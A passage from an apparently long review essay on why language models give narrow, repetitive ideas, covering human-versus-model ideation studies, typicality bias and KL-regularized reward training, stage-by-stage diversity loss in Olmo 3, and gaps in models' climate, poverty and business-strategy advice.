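| Categories, all ideas | 28 | 23 | 19 | 18 |
| Combinations, all ideas | 208 | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Combinations, ten sessions or people | 59.2 | 39.5 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Categories, first ideas of ten sessions or people | 14.29 | 8.71 | 4.22 | 9.14 |
| New categories per further idea | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.992 | 0.895 |

As a group, people covered more than twice as many combinations as GPT-4o, 208 against 89. As the last two rows show, the difference appears in the first ideas. Those of ten people touched 14.29 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions touched only 8.71. Within a session, GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate as a person, 1.023 per idea against 1.020. Both rates are far below the maximum of 3, so people and GPT-4o both keep returning to categories they have already used.

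The first ideas from ten fresh sessions of gpt-5.6-sol were even more alike, covering 4.22 categories. Ten identical ideas would cover 3, because each idea has one category on each of three dimensions. Within a session, the model's ideas broadened at a rate of 0.992, close to the rate for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception, because its first ideas were about as varied as GPT-4o's but its sessions broadened significantly more slowly than people's did.

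So a model fixates within a session about as much as a person does, or somewhat more in Gemini's case. The larger problem is that sessions share a starting point. For the official, one session's list may be no narrower than one colleague's, but a hundred sessions are a poor substitute for a hundred colleagues. Increasing the number from ten to 99 added about 50 combinations for GPT-4o sessions and about 150 for people.

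By the same figures, a session that gives ten ideas covers about 12 categories, because the first idea touches three and each of the next nine adds roughly one. Ten sessions that each gave only one idea covered 8.71 categories with GPT-4o and 4.22 with gpt-5.6-sol. Ten ideas from one conversation with these models are therefore likely to be more varied than the first ideas from ten new conversations. Among people, however, ten with one idea each cover 14.29 categories, more than one person with ten ideas.

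This complicates the account of fixation in models. Earlier ideas in a conversation may keep later ones similar to them, but they also keep the model from repeating its most likely answer, and here the second effect seems stronger. A session in which new categories appear slowly is narrow, but its first ideas may not be the cause, because the model might have tended towards only a few categories from the start.

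The study has limits for someone planning policy. It covers a single consumer-product task, and its human participants were paid online volunteers. It measures only breadth, and Deng and colleagues leave open how breadth relates to whether an idea is feasible or useful. Asking for one idea at a time makes the comparison fair, but most users ask for a list. Three models showed the overall gap, which is good evidence that GPT-4o was not a special case, though the exact ratio for heat-wave measures could be quite different.

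### Giving models a habit or a bad example

A closer parallel to Luchins would be to give a model a habit and test whether it keeps using it on a problem with a better solution. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. It used six equations that required the long method and six that had a shortcut because the same numbers appeared on both sides. In one condition, the prompt showed worked examples of the long method before a shortcut problem. A person caught in a mental set would take more steps than necessary, so the study measured the number of steps as well as whether the answer was right. With only six problems per condition, it could easily miss a habit that carries over.

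*Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) found something like a mental set in older GPT models. The models first solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs move between pegs and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. Three versions then applied the same routine to a different task about platforms for filtering water. Their solution obeyed the rules but was not the best one, and the human comparison did better. A hint made GPT-4 do worse, and its new solution broke the platforms every time. The models may have recognised a famous puzzle from their training text and applied its well-known solution, in which case the habit came more from training than from the preceding task.

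Other tests use problems on which a habitual answer fails. *MacGyver* (2023) tests for functional fixedness with 1,683 everyday problems that require using an object in an unusual way, such as a wine bottle as a rolling pin. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used word puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where misleading associations hide the correct groups. A model can score low on such tests for many other reasons, such as understanding physical objects poorly or having too small a vocabulary. To establish fixation, an experimenter also has to show that the model does better without the misleading example or habit, as Luchins's comparison group did.

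Nobody seems to have published a controlled version of Jansson and Smith's experiment on a language model, though it would be cheap to run. Half of the fresh sessions would receive only a brief for a heat-wave plan, and the other half would also receive a sample plan with a deliberate flaw, such as cooling centres that close before the hottest night hours or alerts that reach only smartphone owners. Raters would count how often the flaw appears in each half. A third set of sessions, with a warning about the flaw, would test whether warnings work better on models than they did on engineers. Until someone does this, the claim that models copy flawed examples as people do rests on analogy and on observations like the one about the 3D printer.

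### Same pattern, different causes

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that models have design fixation too, but for different reasons than people. They attribute it in people to functional fixedness, mental set and a tendency to take the path of least effort, and in models mainly to unbalanced training data and the architecture. Their definition covers any restriction of a model's output that limits diversity and originality, including restrictions from the user's prompt. This is too broad for diagnosis because it doesn't distinguish a narrow session from a shared starting point.

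Deng and colleagues describe two mechanisms that psychologists have proposed for fixation in people: recalling some items from memory makes related ones harder to recall, and people reuse an example without realising they took it from somewhere. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) found more brain activity in areas associated with visual and spatial processing when engineers worked with an example than without one. That fits with people holding on to the picture they have seen, but the extra activity could also come from merely looking at it or remembering it.

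*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) offers the closest thing to a mechanism for fixation in models. On tasks with many correct solutions, it measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text at each layer of the network. Attention in the middle layers was narrower with short reasoning than with long reasoning. The paper hypothesizes that a model using short reasoning settles on one line of thought too early. The measurements are consistent with that, but they show only a correlation, and narrow attention could be either a cause or a result of settling on an answer.

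People and models may have something in common at a more abstract level. The subtitle of *Exposure effects in design idea generation* asks whether copying in people is unconscious conformity or "a product of sampling probability". On the second view, an example makes a designer more likely to draw certain ideas from memory. This is close to a literal description of a language model, whose next words depend on probabilities that the earlier text has shifted. But the probabilities may shift for different reasons in people and in models, and a remedy has to act on those reasons.

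Attempts to break fixation affect people and models differently. Deng and colleagues found that an instruction to make a set of short ideas more different from one another reduced fixation in the models they tested but made no meaningful difference to people. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues list short breaks among the strategies that researchers have explored for designers, but a break has no effect on a model, because the text of the conversation doesn't change in the meantime. A new session removes the earlier ideas more completely than a person could forget them, but the model tends to start again from the same first idea.

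## Why models return to the familiar answer

A new session contains no earlier ideas, so the shared starting point must come from what the model learned before the conversation. Researchers have traced it to the pre-training text, the people who rate answers, the mathematics of reward training and the choice of example answers. These explanations partly compete, but several describe different stages of one process.

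### One distribution learned from many writers

A base model learns from text written by a vast number of people. Its probabilities approximate how often each possible continuation of a sentence would appear across all of their writing. Every session draws on the same pooled distribution.

Pooling alone doesn't make the answers alike, though. Suppose that, of all the people who write about heat deaths, 50% would first propose cooling centres, 30% heat alerts and 20% evening calls on people who live alone. A model that had learned these shares exactly would, over a hundred sessions, open with evening calls about twenty times, just as a hundred of the writers would. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a general version of this point. It measures sameness by the collision probability C, the chance that two separate answers to one request coincide, which is 38%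 for the shares above. For a target distribution p and a model q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error from using q to predict text that comes from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, so a nearly perfect predictor has nearly the same variety as the text it predicts.

So if most sessions open with cooling centres, either the text that usually follows such a request is less varied than people are, or later training has narrowed the model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that much of the narrowness is already present in the base model. When three small base models continued the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", their metaphors were fairly varied, ranging from a rubber band to a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might. With that change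 alone, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of 100 answers, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

The same three models, each from a different developer, all preferred a shadow as the image for doubt and a bridge for language. Pre-training can therefore explain some of the sameness across companies, but not all of it, because the models had different favourites for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

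Familiar wording in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors on other subjects, 82% of one base model's answers about time compared it to a river. With three less conventional metaphors, 27% did, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 other images.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether example answers can create a favourite. They trained the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, thirty of which showed how to write metaphors about subjects other than the five test topics. This training brought out favourites, which made up 39% of the answers on average. When they added one example per topic that used the favourite image, its share rose to 69%. In another version, the added examples used implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The trained model never used any of the food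 images, even when the request matched the training example word for word.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the last claim, because the model learned the sandwich once its example appeared five to seven times, which is less than 1% of a small training set. Commercial sets contain millions of examples, and if thousands of those mention cooling centres, training could well create a preference that the base model lacked.

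The line between base models and chatbots is also less clear than it used to be. Text written by chatbots is now common online, so an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a base model to continue as a chatbot would. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other models, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be because its pre-training included more text in the form of instructions and answers. It is also unclear how pre-training produces a favourite. In a preliminary analysis, an image's frequency in the training text did not by itself predict whether it would become the favourite.

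### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training could strengthen a model's favourite even if the people comparing answers have no opinion about cooling centres. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, meaning they rate familiar text higher even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements as truer.

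To test the idea, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then used a base model to calculate how likely each response was. The more likely responses tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated strength of the effect, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

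However, part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for clarity, since a clearly organised answer may be more predictable and more useful than a muddled one that is just as correct.

How such a bias affects the trained model follows from the goal of the training. Reward training looks for a distribution π that earns a high average reward R without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. It does so by maximising

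average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

Each answer y starts with its probability in the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution. Now suppose that the reward consists of the answer's true quality plus α log π_ref(y), the bonus for familiarity. The exponential turns the bonus into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplied by the π_ref(y) already in the formula, this gives

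π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1, which increases large shares at the expense of small ones. If α is twice β, for example, γ is 3. For three measures of equal quality, the training then cubes the shares in the reference model and rescales them to add up to 100%:

| First proposal | Share before | Cubed | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
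| Cooling centres | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Heat alerts | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Evening calls | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

Training raises the chance that two sessions open with the same proposal from 38% to 64%, and lowers the effective number of ideas from 2.8 to 1.9. Over ten sessions, an official's chance of seeing evening calls proposed first at least once falls from 89% to 40%. The effect is like setting the temperature to one third, except that it acts on whole answers rather than tokens, and the user can't undo it by changing a setting.

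This calculation assumes that the raters consider the three measures equally good. If they thought evening calls were clearly better, the quality term could outweigh the bonus for familiarity. The power of 3 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer, so the measured α does not translate directly into a value of γ.

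Two later studies bear on the theory but don't settle it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer text to which one particular language model assigns a higher probability than other models do. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. Comparing language models this way removes the effect of text being likely under all of them, so the result concerns a preference for one model's style more than for familiar text in general.

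*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the same model prefers predictable writing when used as a judge. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models used as judges favour text they find easy to predict. Developers now use both people and models to compare answers, so both could introduce typicality bias into training.

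### What reward training does to equally good answers

Even if raters had no bias, reward training could still concentrate the answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution and compare the probabilities of two answers, which removes the scaling factor:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

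If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the difference in reward matters, and its effect is exponential. Suppose cooling centres get a reward of 0.8 and evening calls 0.7. With β at 0.1, cooling centres become about 2.7 times as likely as evening calls. With β at 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting, they become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a number with 44 digits. In practice, the model would then never suggest evening calls, even though raters only slightly preferred cooling centres.

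If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usual in training on checkable tasks, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Training then preserves the favourite's lead over rarer correct answers but does not increase it. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure of diversity, because they call a model diverse only if it makes all the high-reward answers likely.

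A rarer answer y₂ becomes as likely as a more common answer y₁ if its reward is higher by β ln(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)). If β is 0.1, evening calls, at 20%, would need a reward 0.09 higher than cooling centres, at 50%. If β is 0.001, the difference needed is less than 0.001. A weak penalty (a small β) can therefore make an unfamiliar option dominant as long as it scores slightly better. This explains why answers concentrate on one option, but not why that option is the familiar one. For the familiar option to dominate, it must start out more likely in the reference model or be favoured by the raters.

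Other papers describe the role of the penalty differently. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty, citing the common view that this "reverse" direction seeks out a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this view comes from fitting a curve with one peak to a distribution with several. A language model is flexible enough to fit every peak, so the result depends on whether the target distribution has several. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward and holds that the penalty only works against it.

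*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse. The contradiction is only in the wording, because preventing mode collapse here means only keeping every answer's probability above zero. An option whose probability has 43 zeros after the decimal point meets that definition, even though no official will ever see it.

All these formulas describe the end point of perfect training. Actual training stops earlier, and some of it uses no penalty. Lambert points out in a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback that the result about the penalty does not apply in that case. The size of the loss at each stage has to be measured.

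### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Because Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, other researchers can measure each training stage separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared thirteen versions with 7 billion parameters on fifteen tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They sampled sixteen answers per prompt and measured variety as one minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings. For thinking models, they measured only the final answer.

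Besides the Think and Instruct lines, the developers made RL-Zero versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without example answers or preference training. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
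| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss occurs at the first stage. Its 2.3 million example answers came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers consider the likely reason. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, and its largest loss after the first stage occurs in preference training.

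The first column needs careful reading because the Instruct line starts from the Think model after its first stage, not from the base model. Its developers trained that model further on the broader set of examples, which on a typical task restored about 40% of the variety that the first stage had removed. Example answers can therefore widen a model's output as well as narrow it. However, the comparison is less clean than one between two separate lines, because the recovery may partly come from retraining a model that had already narrowed.

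Variety fell most on contested questions, the tasks closest to drawing up a policy. The Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and disputed topics. On stories, variety of meaning fell by 63% while variety of wording rose sharply, so a user who judged the range by the wording would have thought it had increased. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 from either finished model.

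Switching off the written reasoning in the Think models made their answers less accurate but did not restore the variety. The narrowing is therefore in the models' trained weights and does not come from reasoning before answering.

RL-Zero's answers are much worse than Think's, even though it seems the obvious choice for someone who wants options. Its versions solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%. Its stories were no better than the base model's, while stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time.

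A base model's varied answers include many wrong ones, and removing those is a gain. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by ten points overall and by six among correct answers, 60% of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss for following precise instructions about format, 57–64% for mathematics and 38% for one set of programming tasks. It made up less than 10% on another programming set, HumanEval, though measures designed for code still found that the finished model's correct programs were similar in structure.

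Heat-wave measures can't be split this way, because nobody can mark them right or wrong. Training probably removes some useless proposals, such as measures the city has no power to take, but the real losses could be closer to the 83% than to the 10%. Following format instructions is similar to answering a request for options, because many different texts can satisfy either one.

Agreement between sessions is not evidence that an answer is good, because a model that favours a wrong answer will keep repeating it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of sixteen answers made every model tested less accurate than taking a single answer.

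### Which findings conflict

Zhang's team attributes the problem to preference data that favours familiar answers, and GX-Chen's team attributes it to a training algorithm that concentrates the answers. The two explanations are compatible, and either problem could occur without the other. If both occur, raters give the familiar answer a slightly higher reward and a weak penalty turns that small difference into a large one. Neither explains the loss of variety that occurs before preference training begins.

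Those losses are large even in the data of Zhang and colleagues, who measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another openly documented model, with 70 billion parameters. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. More than two thirds of the fall came from the example answers, so typicality bias in preference data can explain at most the rest. The bias might also act earlier, if the people or models that chose the example answers shared it, but the HelpSteer test does not cover that.

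Findings conflict on whether training on example answers reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work by Liu, who found that example answers preserve variety and direct preference optimization reduces it. In Olmo's Think line, however, example answers remove 62% of the variety and preference training only 4%. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the measures, but the results rule out blaming the same stage in every case.

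*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows that training on examples doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Before further training, three of its four models gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough real answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models started out more varied than people and became less varied with training. Training moves a model towards the variety in its examples, and thousands of survey respondents supply much more variety than two teacher models.

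The Olmo analysis can be reconciled with Fortier and colleagues' warning that diversifying the example answers may not help, because the two studies address different questions. The metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues show *which* answer becomes the favourite, which depends greatly on the base model's preferences. The Olmo measurements show *how strongly* the answers concentrate, and this depends on the examples at each stage. Both teams also suspect a limit to what better examples can achieve, and the two Olmo lines ended with almost the same variety despite using different data.

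Fortier and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that convergence is already established after the first stage, training on example answers. They gave four models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After the first stage, the average similarity between answers was 0.79 and 0.81 for two Olmo 3 models, and later stages raised it only slightly. For two Tulu 3 models it was 0.71 and 0.73, and preference training raised it to 0.80 and 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, so the Tulu models may still have been offering quite different ideas after the first stage. However, nearly the same requests produced the most similar answers at every stage, which supports the view that later training strengthens tendencies already present.

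RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, which appears to contradict the theories of reward training. Its training used no penalty, so the answers should have become even more concentrated. The training may have stopped far from the theoretical end point, or rewards for mathematics or code may have little effect on stories and summaries. The evidence gives some support to both explanations. Versions rewarded for working code kept less variety (88%) than those rewarded for following instructions (99%). In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics, where the reward was direct.

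### A narrow default is not a limit on ability

The same kind of training also produces models that make very unfamiliar discoveries. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model built a set of points with more pairs at distance one than Erdős had thought possible. The improvement was tiny, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon increased it. Schneier explains in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that most mathematicians had expected the known arrangement to be nearly the best, so they generally tried to prove the conjecture. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, a field whose experts had no particular reason to work on the problem.

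Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists other results by AI, including a construction of non-sofic groups, algebraic objects that nobody had known to exist. Quanta Magazine describes how AI helped discover an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible.

A mathematical search can succeed despite a narrow default because it can make many attempts and check each one. If a useful idea appears once in a thousand attempts, five thousand attempts will almost certainly produce it, and a proof checker can identify it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which settled nine more of Erdős's problems, wrote its proofs in the language of such a checker. The official asks only once or a few times, and has no program that can recognise a good heat plan. The model can produce a one-in-a-thousand idea, but that idea will almost never be on the official's list.

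How rarely a model gives an idea also depends on the request. When repeatedly asked to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for many states with a probability for each, the averaged probabilities came close to how often the states occur in a large collection of training text. After preference training, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of its base model's variety in poems when asked in this way, compared with less than a quarter when given a plain request. A different request can therefore recover much of the variety missing from the default answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning when the model is in use, but their experiment only tested switching off the reasoning.

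## Which options go missing in advice on policy and strategy

The answers that training makes rare follow a pattern, so a planner who knows which kinds of option a model tends to leave out can look for them elsewhere. Studies of public policy and business strategy find different gaps, but in both fields models favour options already familiar from public discussion.

### What models recommend for the climate crisis

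The most detailed study of such gaps is *Narrowing the Horizon*, by Peter, Simperl and Devlin of King's College London. They made 64 versions of one request by combining four adjectives (such as "best" and "most efficient"), four nouns (such as "action" and "pathway") and four goals, ranging from surviving climate change to resolving the climate crisis. Each version asked for a single sentence, and they put it to each of 29 models 50 times, collecting 92,800 answers in total.

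Twenty-four of the models came from eight open model families, including Llama, Qwen and Olmo. Each family contributed a base model, a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained model. Four more were recent models from leading developers: GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The last was ClimateGPT, trained specifically to answer questions about the climate.

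GPT-5 mini then picked out the key terms in each answer. The researchers grouped 12,000 of these terms with a clustering program and corrected the groups by hand into 48 topics. An algorithm assigned each remaining term to the topic of its nearest labelled neighbours. The algorithm was right almost 90% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

Post-training made renewable energy far more common in the models' answers, and made "socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic systems" much rarer. Renewable energy was even more common in answers from the larger models. The answer from the base version of Gemma 2 was a social and environmental transformation that would treat climate change as a problem of justice, while the answer from its post-trained version was renewable energy with carbon capture and storage.

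The researchers interpret this as a bias towards technical fixes. Earlier writers had criticised the same bias in human discussion of the climate. The researchers cite Karen O'Brien's division of change into practical, political and personal spheres, and argue that the political sphere is being neglected.

Some of what disappeared, however, was not something a person could choose. The typical terms for socio-political approaches are "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will", and an official can't adopt political will as a policy. Carbon pricing, which requires legislation, was counted as a separate topic, and the leading models recommended it more than the earlier ones did. Topics as broad as socio-political approaches don't show whether models leave out specific political measures, such as public ownership of the electricity grid.

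Nuclear energy appeared less often after post-training in the open model families but appeared much more often in the leading models. Neglected topics differ between models, so a planner can't rely on an old list of them.

The wording of the requests probably exaggerated the technical bias. All 64 versions asked for a "concrete" solution, action or the like, and some models interpreted this as the building material. The smaller post-trained Olmo 3 model, for example, recommended a reinforced concrete structure when asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change. "Low-carbon concrete" is also among the typical terms of one of the 48 topics. It is unclear how much of the shift towards engineering this misreading explains.

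### What a log-odds ratio means

The study reports each shift as a log-odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a topic that appears in 30% of answers has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is the odds after a change divided by the odds before it, and the log-odds ratio is its natural logarithm. Zero means no change, positive numbers mean the topic became more common, and negative numbers mean it became rarer.

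Statisticians use this scale because a probability can't exceed 1, while log-odds can take any value. The study's model for each topic is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + family effect + prompt effect,

where α describes the base models and β is the shift that comes with post-training. The last two terms allow for the fact that some model families and some wordings bring up a topic more often than others.

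For renewable energy, β was 3.8 in the large models, so the odds of the topic appearing were e^3.8, or about 44.7, times the odds in the base models. *Narrowing the Horizon* mistakenly describes the topic as about 44.7 times more likely to appear. If renewable energy appeared in 30% of a base model's answers, multiplying the odds by 44.7 would give 19.2, or a probability of 95%, which is about three times as high. A topic that already appears in more than 2.2% of answers cannot become 44.7 times as common, because its share would exceed 100%.

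The ratio of odds and the ratio of shares are nearly the same only when a topic is rare both before and after the change. The paper's reading of its nuclear energy result is therefore less misleading. A log-odds ratio of −2.0 divides the odds by 7.4, so if nuclear energy started at 5%, its share would fall to 0.7%, about a seventh of what it was.

### Poverty and homelessness

The researchers repeated the experiment with requests about poverty and homelessness to see whether the narrowing extended beyond climate questions. They compared the eight base models with the large post-trained ones, using 64 wordings, and sorted the 51,200 answers into 64 topics. The post-trained models' answers were again less varied, with the average distance between the embeddings of the key terms falling from 0.71 to 0.59.

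The table shows some of the shifts in both experiments. The last column makes them comparable by using a hypothetical starting share of 10% of answers for each topic.

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Change in odds | A share of 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 3.8 | × 44.7 | 83% |
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | × 27.1 | 75% |
| Retraining for work | 2.4 | × 11.0 | 55% |
| Nuclear energy | −2.0 | ÷ 7.4 | 1.5% |
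| Landlord reform | −3.1 | ÷ 22.2 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | ÷ 27.1 | 0.4% |

On poverty, models recommend paying everyone an unconditional basic income more after post-training, even though this would be a much larger change than amending landlord law. A simple preference for moderate or technical answers doesn't explain that result. A better explanation may be that basic income is a well-known proposal with a short name, while landlord reform covers many lesser-known measures. The researchers point out that higher incomes alone leave supply-side causes such as predatory evictions in place.

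The requests may also have encouraged this answer. A quarter of them asked how to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", which comes close to describing a basic income. Post-trained models follow instructions more closely than base models do, which may explain part of the increase.

### Two attempts to bring topics back

*Narrowing the Horizon* also tested two countermeasures on the climate requests. In one, the researchers had the four leading models draft and revise in three steps. They first asked for fifteen short ideas, then told the model to make them bolder and more different from one another, and finally repeated the original request for one sentence.

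The prompt made the key terms in the answers more varied. Renewable energy and energy efficiency appeared somewhat less consistently, and some of the rarer topics came up slightly more often. But most answers still left out alternative economic systems, and clean transport became rarer.

This test is stricter than someone who wants a list needs, because the researchers scored only the final sentence. In their sample conversation, the revised ideas included a ban on diesel fleets and legal liability for carbon in supply chains. Neither appeared in the final sentence, which returned to electrification, low-carbon materials and efficient construction. A planner reading all fifteen ideas would have seen both. Still, the revised list was less varied than the prompt demanded, since three of the fifteen ideas involved cement, probably because of the word "concrete".

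The other countermeasure was to use ClimateGPT. Of all the post-trained models, it kept the widest range of key terms and came closest to the base models in how often it mentioned each topic, although it also changed how often some topics came up, especially alternative economic systems. The researchers conclude that a collection of smaller, specialised models could preserve more perspectives than a few general ones. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one specialised model. ClimateGPT, which dates from 2024, differs from the others in age and training method as well as subject, and any of these could explain its range.

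### Why one sentence is a weak test of a list

Each request in the climate study asked for one answer, described as "best", "most efficient", "most promising" or "recommended". The study therefore shows what models put first, which is what a person who asks a quick question will see. A model that names renewable energy every time might still include public transport or a carbon tax in a list of ten, but the study didn't test longer lists.

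Another limitation is that the researchers used the cheap, fast versions of the leading models, because sampling the strongest versions thousands of times would have cost too much. The strongest versions may have different gaps, as the reversal on nuclear energy suggests.

The researchers accept that a base model's range of topics, which is their baseline, can't show which topics are valuable either, and that some exclusions may be desirable. The Qwen3 base model blamed eating animals for four degrees of warming by the end of the century and proposed a plant-based diet. Renewable energy may deserve to appear more often than it does in a base model's output. A topic that has become rare is therefore worth checking, but its rarity doesn't show that leaving it out would make the decision worse.

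### Strategy advice and "trendslop"

Language models also prefer familiar answers when they give business advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked seven models to choose between two strategies for a company in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026). They tested GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok and three others in about 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026).

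The choices represented seven standard tensions in strategy:

- exploring new business or exploiting what the company already does well;
- centralising or decentralising decisions;
- planning for the short or the long term;
- competing or collaborating with other firms;
- changing radically or step by step;
- differentiation, meaning a distinctive product, or commodification, meaning a standard product that competes mainly on price;
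- automating work or augmenting it, meaning that technology helps employees instead of replacing them.

In most of these tensions, the models almost always chose the same side, favouring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The main exception was the choice between exploring and exploiting, where ChatGPT tended towards exploring and other models towards exploiting.

The researchers had expected the choices to vary with the company's circumstances, because a firm about to run out of money may need to put the short term first. They tried companies ranging from start-ups to conglomerates, but detailed descriptions reduced the biases only modestly, according to the summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. Rewording the request or asking for arguments on both sides often made little difference.

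The order of the options can also affect a forced choice. Columbia Business School describes a separate study in which models overwhelmingly favoured whichever option came first. Unless the experimenter swaps the order, a model that picks differentiation every time may be responding partly to its position. Someone using a model to compare two policies can ask again with the order reversed, and if the answer changes, it is unreliable.

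Romasanta and colleagues call the pattern "trendslop" and attribute it to the training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have positive associations and words such as "commodification" have negative ones. If they are right, the labels may be part of the problem. A manager would more naturally ask whether to sell a good product cheaply, and that wording might make a model more likely to recommend the less fashionable strategy.

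The experiment gives a model two options and measures which it prefers, so it doesn't test whether the model would have thought of both. A model that always recommends differentiation might still list low prices as an alternative. In fact, when the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended combining the two strategies. The university's summary calls this a "hybrid trap" because mixed strategies can leave a company without clear priorities.

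Romasanta and colleagues still recommend using models to expand the set of strategic options, while leaving the decision to people. They advise asking explicitly for strong arguments for the less fashionable side. The official who is planning for heat waves, for example, could ask for the best case for measures that would last only one summer. Otherwise, a model that favours the long term might write mostly about trees and pale paving, which will do little for people this July.

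### Writing options beyond the two given

A study from June 2026 started from the same kind of two-way choice but asked models to add to it. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues assembled 307 moral dilemmas, about half of them based on film plots and half on situations that AI systems might face. Each dilemma offered two options, and the researchers added two more:

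- A *compromise* keeps at least one important aim from each side and includes a definite rule for trading them off.
- A *reframed alternative* changes the problem, for instance by bringing in a moral principle or an affected person that the original options ignored, or by changing the period or institution involved.

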